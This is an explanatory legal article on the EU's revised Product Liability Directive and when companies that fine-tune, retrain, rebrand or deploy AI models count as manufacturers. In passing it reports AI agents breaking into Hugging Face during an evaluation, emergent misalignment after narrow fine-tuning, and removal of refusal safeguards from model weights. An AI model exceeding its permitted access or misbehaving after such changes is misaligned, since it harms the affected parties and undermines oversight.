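# The EU's revised Product Liability Directive: who is liable when an AI product is modified, integrated or resold

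## What the directive covers and how a claim works

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union, the rules come from a directive, a law that requires member states to write certain rules into their national law. The first product liability directive dates from 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adopted on 23 October 2024, replaces it and extends the rules to software, including AI systems.

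The directive imposes liability without fault. Unlike in an ordinary negligence case, the victim does not have to show that the company was careless, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Once these are proved, even a company that took every reasonable precaution has to pay unless it can prove one of a short list of defences. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, written for small Austrian firms, Januschewsky (2026) compares app sellers under the new rules to kettle makers.

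Lawyers disputed whether software was a "product" under the 1985 directive. In the new directive's recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles, EU legislators gave that uncertainty as one of their grounds for replacing the old law. They also wrote that victims had trouble gathering evidence as products grew more complex, and that restrictions on claims kept some people from compensation. The new directive removes one such restriction, a €500 deductible on property damage.

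### Product, claimant and damage

Software is a product whether it is installed on a device, accessed over a network or used as a cloud service. The directive covers a free app if a business supplies it in the course of its commercial activity, but not open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. It does not cover services themselves, except digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system.

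The directive does not count information as a product. The legislators' examples of information are media files, e-books and the "mere source code" of software, as opposed to the program that someone runs. The text does not settle whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information, like a wrong dosage printed in an e-book, or the behaviour of a defective program. The second reading seems better, since the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution" and the advice exists only because the program ran. But no court has yet had a case under the new rules.

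The directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation. If a warehouse robot wrecks a company's stock, the company has to rely on its contracts or other national law. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, and organisations can sue on behalf of a group of victims where EU or national law allows it.

The damage must then fall into one of the classes in Article 6. The first is death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe such psychological damage as harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress alone is not enough. Damage to property is also covered, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes. The defective product itself is excluded, so a buyer whose smart oven burns down the kitchen can claim under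 this law for the kitchen but not for the oven.

The revised directive adds the destruction or corruption of data to the damage victims can claim for, but limits claims involving work use more tightly than it does for property. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private life can claim for the laptop, but not for a file used for both, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits. If the victim can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there is no loss to compensate.

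Several of the harms people most often associate with AI, including pure economic loss (money lost without injury, property damage or data loss), privacy infringements and discrimination, do not by themselves trigger liability under Article 6. If a screening system rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she has no claim under the directive. Neither does an investor who loses savings on an AI system's bad trades. Both may have claims under other laws, which the directive does not affect. For damage that qualifies, victims recover all material losses, and national law determines whether they also receive compensation for pain and suffering.

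### Defect, evidence and presumptions

Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app whose AI system reads his glucose values and recommends insulin doses. The app recommends far too much insulin, he follows the advice, and he ends up in hospital. Under the directive, the app is a product because it is software, and he can claim for his injury because he is a natural person. He still has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

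Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may rightly expect or that EU or national law requires. The test is objective and depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what a particular user hoped for. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity requirements and the needs of the product's intended users. A warning in the manual does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe. The later release of a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

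Two of the factors in Article 7 matter especially for AI. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, this means that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Courts must also consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale if the manufacturer can still update the software.

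The injured man cannot see the test results, logs and records of earlier complaints that would decide the matter, because the company holds them. Article 9 lets him ask the court to order disclosure once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read the documents. It can also require the company to present technical material in a form that a layperson can follow. Under the recitals, evidence includes documents that the company has to create by compiling what it already holds. National drafts differ on this point. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026), a survey, reports that the Danish draft expressly allowed such orders, while the Finnish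 draft confined courts to existing material and excluded fines.

Article 10 then gives him several shortcuts, each a presumption that the company may rebut. The court presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- he shows that the app breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

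The legislators give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A dose ten times too high might qualify, but one only somewhat too high probably would not. If a claimant establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

All of this may not be enough if the company hands over everything and neither he nor his expert can say how the model got from his glucose values to that dose. Article 10(4) provides a further presumption for this situation. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, he need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the harm, depending on which he cannot prove. He must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it, and the recitals expressly state that a claimant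 need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they obscure the causal link. The company can contest every step, for example by showing that he typed in a wrong value.

How much this helps will depend on national judges. The legislators wanted to lower the standard of proof without reversing the burden, and they put no figure on "likely". The wording may also vary between member states. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer review of all 27 countries, found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive does not expressly allow states to vary that threshold, so the difference may be challenged in court.

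Liability under the directive does not require fault, but a company can avoid it by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was in its control could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer might use this defence for a failure that no known test would have caught. The defence is hard to use because the developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Member states may also exclude it to some extent. Finland's draft law omits it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

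A victim has three years to sue from the day they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product first came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A clause in the terms of service cannot limit or remove the company's liability to the victim.

### From when, and under whose law

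The new rules apply to a product if its first commercial supply in the EU ("placing on the market") takes place after 8 December 2026 or, if nobody had supplied it before, if its first commercial use there ("putting into service") does. The date of the accident is irrelevant. A device first sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures someone in 2030, unless a substantial modification has turned it into a new product in the meantime.

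The directive's original text applied it to products first sold "after 9 December 2026" and kept the old directive for those sold before that date, so neither covered a product first sold on 9 December. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 closed the gap by changing the phrase to "after 8 December 2026".

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive by bringing the necessary national laws into force, and many will be late. The table shows how Reed Smith classified the member states in late summer, with later developments in Germany and Austria added.

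| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026), Croatia (July 2026), Germany (October 2026) |
| Draft legislation | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

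The Bundestag passed the German act on 8 October, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December, which makes adoption by the deadline very unlikely. The Dutch bill was among the most advanced in late summer, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) said on 30 November that readers could hold software makers liable from 9 December. This suggests that the Netherlands is on schedule but does not establish that the act has passed. Italy had a draft in late summer, while France had got as far as an interministerial working group. The Irish government told parliament that it expected to meet the deadline, according to Cooney of the law firm William Fry, but Reed Smith found no published Irish draft.

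The delay matters because the directive, as Freeman and colleagues put it, "does not apply directly", so nobody can enforce the directive itself against a private company. Article 24 addresses it to the member states, and the articles on compensation instruct them to "ensure that" victims can claim. A company has to pay under these rules only once a state has put them into national law, and a state's failure to do so is not the company's breach. Until Austria acts, a person injured there by a new AI product has to rely on the product liability act of 1988 or on general contract and negligence law.

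The European Commission can take action against the member states that missed the deadline. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the government has two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes a round of such letters in September over other directives. This procedure puts pressure on governments but does not compensate victims.

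### The AI Act and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU regulates the safety of AI separately, in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act's two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses an AI system professionally. The Product Liability Directive's recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer but contain no such statement about deployers.

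In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for harms that product liability does not cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, during a wider campaign to simplify European legislation and help the EU's economy compete.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that AI companies should be liable for harm, as the charger's maker is. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.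 Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a week earlier, in Dublin, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had taken a position similar to Kokalari's.

The phone charger comparison only weakly supports van Sparrentak's argument, because the new product liability rules already treat an AI system much like a charger. Her point about testing is stronger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and the directive may not cover a system still in testing, which may not yet have been placed on the market or put into service. On prevention,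 Kokalari and Virkkunen can point out that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act since August 2026. But fines do not compensate anyone, and their argument offers little on compensation.

The disagreement is not strictly along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who is from the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

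## How to decide whether a change makes someone the manufacturer

A hospital, reseller or software firm that changes someone else's product can legally become its manufacturer. Under Article 8(2) of the directive, as corrected, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service is treated as its manufacturer. They must then compensate victims even if they were not at fault, as the original manufacturer would. A court must answer four questions, and Article 8(2) does not apply if the answer to any of them is no. The person may still be liable for negligence under national law.

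### Was the product already on the market or in service?

A change is a substantial modification only if it comes after the product's first commercial supply or use in the EU. Earlier changes are part of ordinary production, so Article 8(2) does not apply to them. For example, if a contractor rewrites part of a health app before the publisher launches it, the publisher is the manufacturer of the app and the contractor may be the manufacturer of a component.

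Developers may change software every week, and recital 40 of the directive applies the same principles to these updates as to any other change. A bug fix therefore doesn't normally turn an app into a new product, but an update does if it is a substantial modification. An AI system's continuous learning can also turn it into a new product.

### Is the change substantial?

Under Article 4(18), a court uses any threshold that EU or national product safety law sets for the product. If there is none, the change must meet both parts of the directive's own test. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

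Recital 39 describes the fallback test differently from the article. Under the recital, a change is substantial if it does any one of the following: alters the product's intended functions, affects its compliance with safety requirements, or changes its risk profile. Suppose a refurbisher replaces the flame-resistant casing of a heater with cheaper plastic, and no safety law sets a threshold for heaters. This change is substantial under the recital because the heater is now more dangerous. It does not seem to be substantial under the article, because the heater's purpose and type are the same and it heats as well as before.

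The article prevails over the recital, because recitals can help a court interpret a provision but cannot replace it. Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, also treats the article as the binding text. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, sent to parliament in February 2026, does the same and requires both parts. The result is awkward in the heater case, and a judge might well stretch "performance" to include fire resistance.

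The first route will matter more for many AI products. The table compares four safety laws. It draws on Ampovska's quotations and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

| Safety law | Changes that pass the threshold | Changes outside it |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 13(3) | The initial risk assessment did not foresee the change, and it creates a new or different hazard or raises the risk | Changes that consumers make, or have others make, for their own use |
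| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 16 | The change gives the device a new intended purpose or may affect its compliance | Translating the manufacturer's information; some repackaging |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | The change affects compliance with essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | Repairs that do neither |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose | Changes that the provider determined in advance for a system that keeps learning |

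The differences can decide a case. For example, if a workshop rebuilds a customer's ordinary bicycle at his request and the frame snaps, the consumer exclusion in the General Product Safety Regulation keeps the workshop from becoming the bicycle's manufacturer, so the customer has to rely on contract or negligence. The directive's fallback test has no such exclusion, though a person who alters a product at home and keeps it does not meet the later requirement of commercial supply or use.

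The threshold for medical devices is lower. Under Article 16 of the Medical Devices Regulation, a person takes on the manufacturer's duties if a modification *may* affect compliance, even if the device still complies. This probably counts as a threshold of the kind Article 4(18) of the directive refers to, because Recital 39 bases the modifier's liability on their responsibility for the product under safety law, and Article 16 assigns that responsibility. A defendant could still argue that it does not count, and that the fallback applies, because Article 16 does not use the word "substantial".

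Under the AI Act, a change is compared with the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before its release. A provider can therefore decide in advance how much room to leave for later changes, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028. Until then, some systems will have no AI Act assessment for a court to compare the change with. The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification but, according to Ampovska, had not done so by July.

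The directive has no rule for choosing between several safety laws that cover the same product. Its wording suggests that a change is substantial if it passes any relevant threshold.

Much depends on what the original manufacturer foresaw, and the evidence is in its files. A claimant who sues only the company that made the change may not get the original manufacturer's risk assessment, because that company may not have it. The directive's disclosure rules bind the parties to the case, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Claimants therefore have a practical reason to sue both companies.

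#### Settings, unusual uses and repairs

Using a product in a new way without changing it does not make someone its manufacturer. Ampovska argues that this applies to a doctor who uses an unaltered AI system outside its approved purpose. National malpractice law covers that situation. Ampovska's argument fits Article 4(18), which requires "a modification of a product".

Changes to settings are harder to classify. CERRE describes a company that uses the vendor's configuration screen to change how a recruitment system scores applicants. This may change the risk without changing the code or the training data. Under the directive, the outcome will often depend on whether the vendor's risk assessment covered that range of settings. The assessment probably should have covered any option the screen offers.

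A change to one product can also make another dangerous. In a second example from CERRE, one hospital system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update to the first could cause the second to miss a deteriorating patient. Nobody has modified the second system, so its maker remains its manufacturer. The claimant would have to argue that the second system was defective because it could not handle the foreseeable effects of a product used alongside it.

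A repair that is not a substantial modification creates no liability under the directive. The recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) treat repairs as maintenance if they neither put compliance at risk nor change the product's intended purpose. Under *Recital 42* of the same act, refurbishment is not necessarily a substantial modification either, for instance if the product's functions and level of risk stay the same. But what the work is called does not decide whether it is substantial. Ampovska cites the legal scholar Grau, who concluded in 2024 that repair, refurbishment and remanufacturing can all be substantial modifications if they meet the criteria in safety law.

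Some in industry fear that the threshold is too low. Ampovska reports that the European Justice Forum proposed that the German law count only a *significant* change in hazard or risk, so that small software updates would not turn anyone into a manufacturer. The worry is reasonable, but Article 3 of the directive forbids national rules that lower the level of protection, so a single member state has little room to add "significant" to its law.

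### Did the change happen outside the manufacturer's control?

Article 4(5) defines the manufacturer's control in two ways. Under point (a), a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to it. Under point (b), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

According to recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component or connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. A robot maker that publishes a programming interface has not approved everything that others build with it, but a maker of smart home appliances that agrees to another firm's updates has consented to them. The recital does not mention modifications in general, but the German federal government applies the same idea of consent to them.

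Point (b) causes a serious difficulty for connected products, because their makers can usually send updates. If that ability alone puts every change within the maker's control, a third party who rewrites a device's software would not become a manufacturer, and the original maker could be liable for a change it knew nothing about. Article 8(2) would then mostly apply to products that nobody can update. That is hard to reconcile with recital 40, which extends the rules on modification to software.

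The German bill avoids this result. Under section 5, a person who modifies the product without the original manufacturer's consent becomes the manufacturer. The German government derives this consent requirement from point (a) alone. The ability to send updates appears only in section 8, which concerns the date as of which a court judges whether the product was defective. Recital 19 supports this division because it covers the manufacturer's control over a *product* it can still update, and does not mention changes made by others.

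This seems the better reading because it distinguishes control over the product from control over a particular change. Its weakness is that Article 4(5) is a single definition for the whole directive, and a defendant who altered a connected device can rely on the definition's literal wording. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU.

### Did the modifier then supply the product or put it into service?

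A business that sells the modified product, or gives it away as part of its commercial activity, clearly meets this condition. It is harder to decide whether an organisation meets it by modifying a product and continuing to use it.

Under Article 4(9), only the first use of a product that nobody has placed on the market counts as putting it into service. A hospital that bought its scanner can argue that nothing it does now puts the scanner into service, because the manufacturer placed it on the market years ago.

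Under that argument, though, nobody could ever put a modified product into service, and the words "puts it into service" in Article 8(2) would have no effect, because a substantial modification can only happen to a product that is already on the market or in service. The words make sense if the modified product is a new one that has not yet been used, as recital 39 describes it. Under recital 40, modified software enters the market or service at the time of the modification.

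In-house use therefore probably counts, most clearly where the change is to software. Article 4(10)(c) supports this, since it treats a person who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer. Public bodies are unlikely to be exempt just because they are not businesses, because Recital 26 gives products made for a publicly funded service as an example of commercial activity.

### What changes for the modifier and the original manufacturer

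The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect (Article 11(1)(g)). A firm that installs new navigation software in a delivery robot could use this defence if the battery caught fire, provided that the software did not change how the robot used the battery. The firm may find this hard to prove if the parts interact.

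A new ten-year expiry period also begins when someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service (Article 17(1)(b)). Without this rule, a person injured by a nine-year-old machine that a company rebuilt last year might have only months left to sue.

The original manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. This is its natural answer to a stranger's modification. Under Article 11(2), however, it loses the defence if the defect results from any of the following within its control:

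- a related service;
- software, including updates;
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe; or
- a substantial modification.

The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. But if a manufacturer could have supplied an update needed to keep the product safe, it cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold. Recital 51 makes an exception where the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

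The German bill may go further than this. Section 9(2) removes the defence if a substantial modification caused the defect and the manufacturer had control in any of the ways listed in section 8, which include just being able to send updates. Read literally, this could make the original manufacturer liable, along with the modifier, for a modification made by a stranger. The German government's explanatory notes mention this liability only for modifications under the manufacturer's control, a narrower reading that fits the directive better.

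Ampovska also cites Parziale's 2025 warning that manufacturers might present a later software defect as one that existed from the start but that nobody could have discovered. That would bring it under the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Article 11(2) does not remove. This argument should rarely succeed while the manufacturer can still update the product, because its period of control has not ended.

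### A hospital changes its safety settings

Ampovska imagines a hospital that buys an AI system for finding lung nodules on CT scans and retrains it on 5,000 of its own scans, mostly from elderly, high-risk patients. The system later misses a nodule in a 72-year-old, whose cancer progresses. She concludes that the hospital has become the manufacturer. She says that overriding safety parameters can have the same effect.

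The manufacturer sells the system to the hospital on 1 June 2026. The radiologists find that it raises too many false alarms. On 1 March 2027, the hospital's engineers override a locked setting so that the system flags fewer nodules, and the department uses it from that day. In September 2027, the system misses a nodule that it would have flagged before the change. On 10 January 2028, the patient learns what happened. The hospital is in a member state that has transposed the directive.

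The first answer is yes, since the manufacturer had placed the system on the market nine months before the change.

The second answer is also yes, though not quite for Ampovska's reason. She applies the General Product Safety Regulation, which mainly covers consumer products and largely gives way to sector-specific law, so the Medical Devices Regulation is the safer basis. Under its Article 16, it is enough that a change may affect the system's compliance, and a setting that makes the system miss more nodules may do so. The fallback test leads to the same result if the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee anyone overriding the lock, because the system performs differently and the risk of an undetected cancer is higher.

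The manufacturer neither knew of the change nor agreed to it, but it can still send updates. On the literal reading of Article 4(5)(b), that puts the change within the manufacturer's control, so the hospital would not be treated as the manufacturer. On the German reading, the change was outside the manufacturer's control. On the last question, the hospital put the modified system into service on 1 March 2027, the day it changed the software.

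The hospital is therefore liable as a manufacturer if the patient proves that the modified system was defective and that the missed nodule worsened her illness. The new rules apply because the modified system entered service after 8 December 2026. She has until January 2031 to sue, and her right to compensation would normally expire in March 2037 in any case. The hospital cannot use the defence for unaffected parts, because the defect lies in the setting it changed. Any claim about the original system stays under the 1985 rules and expires in June 2036.

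If the manufacturer had approved the new setting in writing on 20 February 2027, the change would be within its control, so the hospital would not become a manufacturer. The patient could sue the original manufacturer, which could no longer argue that the system was safe when it left the factory. The new rules should also apply to that claim, because the modified system entered service in March 2027. To recover from the hospital, the patient would have to prove negligence under national law.

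## Applying the test to companies that adapt or deploy AI models

A company that builds an app on someone else's AI model will usually be the app's manufacturer, even if it doesn't modify the model. Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one made, sells one under their own brand or makes one for their own use. This definition doesn't require a substantial modification, so a claimant can often skip the four questions of Article 8(2) and sue the company whose name is on the app.

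### Building or branding an AI product

Suppose a physiotherapy company pays for access to a general-purpose AI model, adds an interface and instructions, and sells the result as an exercise coach for people recovering from knee surgery. The company has developed a software product, and the model is a component of it.

This puts the company in a worse position than someone who modifies a finished product. Under Article 8(1), it is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. It cannot use the defence for unaffected parts, because Article 11(1)(g) gives that defence only to people who become manufacturers under Article 8(2). If the coach recommends a harmful exercise because of a flaw in the original model, the company has to compensate the patient and can then try to recover the money from the model's developer.

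A company that builds software only for itself also counts as the manufacturer of that software. If a logistics firm develops an AI system to steer its own forklifts, a visitor hit by one of them can sue the firm under the directive.

Branding can make a company count as the manufacturer even if it did no development work. The leading case is *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024), which the EU's Court of Justice decided under the 1985 directive. A driver bought a Ford in Italy in 2001, and its airbag failed in an accident later that year. The German company Ford WAG had made the car. Ford Italia had only distributed it, and said its invoice had named Ford WAG as the producer.

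The court ruled that a supplier in this position presents itself as the producer if the mark on the product matches both the manufacturer's name and the distinctive part of the supplier's own name. This applies even if the supplier did not put the mark there. The judges reasoned that such a supplier uses the shared name to win customers' trust, and that a victim should not have to find out who made the product. The victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the supplier can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer under national law.

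*Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025), a commentary on the case, argues that the ruling will shape the new law because Article 4(10)(b) contains the same provision. The European Parliament and Council gave a similar reason in recital 36, which they adopted two months before the judgment: a company that puts its name on a product gives the impression that it helped to make the product or takes responsibility for it. A bank that puts its logo on a chatbot built by another firm is therefore its manufacturer. A European sales subsidiary that shares its name with the American developer whose model it sells is probably a manufacturer too. A reseller is not a manufacturer if it has an unrelated name and offers the model under the developer's brand.

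In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg examine how the AI Act and the directive apply to adapted models. They suggest that a company can avoid becoming the provider of a rebranded model under the AI Act by giving it a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". This would be risky under the directive, because a made-up product name can still be the company's trademark.

Article 8(2) still matters when a company changes a product it did not build, as in Ampovska's hospital example, or fine-tunes a model and passes it on. It also affects whether the original developer can blame someone else for the change.

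### Which adaptations are substantial

Safety law sets no clear threshold for when a change to a general-purpose model counts as a substantial modification, so the directive's fallback test probably applies. Under that test, a change is substantial if it alters the model's performance, purpose or type in an unforeseen way and also makes the model more hazardous. One difficulty, which CERRE points out for the AI Act, is that general-purpose systems have no conformity assessment that fixes their intended purpose. The developer's own risk assessment may also be vague about what the model is for.

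Prompts and settings are rarely substantial modifications. Hacker and Holweg argue that this is because prompts and settings do not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A better reason under the directive is that the developer will normally have foreseen such changes, since it built the model to take instructions and chose the range of settings. But standing instructions that turn a general assistant into a medical adviser can change both its purpose and the risk of injury. Hacker and Holweg make a similar exception for a custom chatbot that poses as a doctor without safeguards.

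Retrieval, in which the system looks up documents before it answers, does not change the weights either. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that consults outdated manuals and causes injuries to workers. They attribute the fault to the system around the model and would have the workers rely on tort law, the national law on wrongful harm. But an injured worker should also have a claim under the directive against the company that built the assistant, because the assistant is a product even though the outdated manual is only information. Retrieval is likely to count as modifying the model itself only in unusual cases, such as a connection to sensitive nuclear documents.

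Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the physiotherapy company trains the model on a few thousand conversations to give it a warmer tone, the developer probably foresaw that kind of change, and the risk of injury stays about the same. But Hacker and Holweg class fine-tuning on biased or risky data as a substantial modification, even if the training run is small.

Small fine-tuning runs can also have unintended effects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The fallback test depends on how the product and its risks have changed, whatever the modifier intended, so a narrow and apparently modest run could count as a substantial modification.

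Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and the adapted model to find such changes. The results would also be valuable evidence for a claimant. The presumptions in Article 10 help a claimant prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, but they do not help prove that a modification was substantial.

Heavy retraining is more likely to pass the threshold. Moving a model from medicine to law, for example, changes its purpose and much of its performance. Hacker and Holweg also count reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer. Their example is a chatbot that is trained without regard to psychological warning signs and then gives harmful advice to vulnerable users. Under the fallback test, though, even a large change is not substantial unless it affects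 the hazard or raises the risk.

Removing safeguards is the clearest case. Someone who alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests changes how it performs and makes it more hazardous, often with very little computing power. They should not succeed in arguing that the developer foresaw this because its risk assessment mentions that people strip safeguards from models. A change should count as "foreseen" only if the developer assessed it and accepted it as part of the product's life, not if it merely predicted the change. Otherwise, people who disable safeguards would be protected whenever the developer's risk assessment was thorough enough to predict it.

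Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Hacker and Holweg generally treat the result as a new model. The same approach works under the directive because the company that trains the smaller model has developed its own product. That company is therefore a manufacturer under Article 4(10), and there is no need to apply Article 8(2).

### The one-third threshold

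The AI Act raises the separate question of whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with duties such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As a guide, it suggested treating a modifier as a provider if its own training run uses more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model.

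For a base model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes this model with 10²⁰ operations is below the threshold by a factor of 10,000.

If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3×10²², is more than 300 times what the company's run used. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the threshold, but expected more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

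Hacker and Holweg, who worked from a consultation draft of the guidelines, think a compute threshold is useful but insufficient. They would add a "consequence scan", based on a method engineers use to list the ways a product can fail and rank them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier would normally become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk from the modification.

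They then extend this to product liability. In their view, the AI Act is the more specific safety law for AI, so its concept of substantial modification should also decide cases under Article 4(18) of the directive. A company that becomes a new provider by modifying a model would automatically become a new manufacturer if the other conditions of Article 8(2) are met.

This is persuasive for high-risk AI systems, because the AI Act defines substantial modification for them, but much less so for general-purpose models. The law firm Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2024) pointed out that the Act does not explicitly provide such a concept for these models. The Act's definition concerns AI systems and compares a change with the conformity assessment and the high-risk requirements. Hacker and Holweg apply the rules on high-risk systems to models by analogy, while the Commission's figure is only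 an indicative criterion in guidelines. It is doubtful that either the analogy or the figure is a safety rule that lays down a threshold, as Article 4(18) requires.

Even for AI systems, a provider is not always a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg write that a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. But the department has not modified a product, so Article 8(2) does not make it a manufacturer. Recital 13 gives some support to the opposite view because it treats AI system providers as manufacturers, but a recital cannot add a category to Article 4(10).

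Compute is also a poor measure of hazard. A small training run can remove a model's safeguards, while a very large one that teaches it Finnish may not make it more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg designed the consequence scan to address this, but it serves the AI Act's purposes and can miss ordinary injuries. They accept that a faulty maintenance assistant could kill a worker, but they would not treat its builder as a new model provider, because they give builders of retrieval systems that status only when the risks are catastrophic.

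A court could still use the threshold as evidence, because a model retrained with more than a third of the original compute probably performs differently in ways that the developer did not foresee. The court would still have to look at what changed and whether the risk increased if the company used less compute than that.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, it uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the weights. This change is probably within the developer's control under Article 4(5), because the developer does the training and can update the result. If so, the customer does not become the model's manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the developer cannot escape liability by proving that the model was safe when first released. The Commission's guidelines are consistent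 with this, since they list control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who modified a model under the AI Act.

It is harder to say who manufactured the modified model if the developer's terms forbid medical uses and the physiotherapy company uploads patient records for fine-tuning anyway. The developer agreed to fine-tuning in general but not to this use. On the literal reading of Article 4(5), the change is still within the developer's control, because the developer ran the training and can update the model. On the German reading, which depends on consent, the physiotherapy company would find it harder to deny that it is the manufacturer of the modified model. The company is liable for the exercise coach on either reading.

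When a company downloads a model's weights, it trains its own copy on its own computers. The developer can publish a new version but cannot correct that copy remotely, so the developer's control depends largely on the licence. If the licence prohibits modification, the developer has not consented to it. A free and open-source licence, as the Commission understands the term, allows anyone to alter the model. This goes further than not prohibiting changes. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component or connection merely by not prohibiting it.

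A literal reading of Article 4(5) could therefore put every change to a commercially released open model within the developer's control, because the article covers substantial modifications that the manufacturer authorises. The developer might then be liable for changes made by people it has no connection with, who would themselves avoid liability under Article 8(2). A court could prevent this by holding that a copyright licence does not amount to consent to a particular change. Recital 18 gives some support for this, since its examples involve a manufacturer that agrees to another firm's updates or presents another firm's component as part of its own product.

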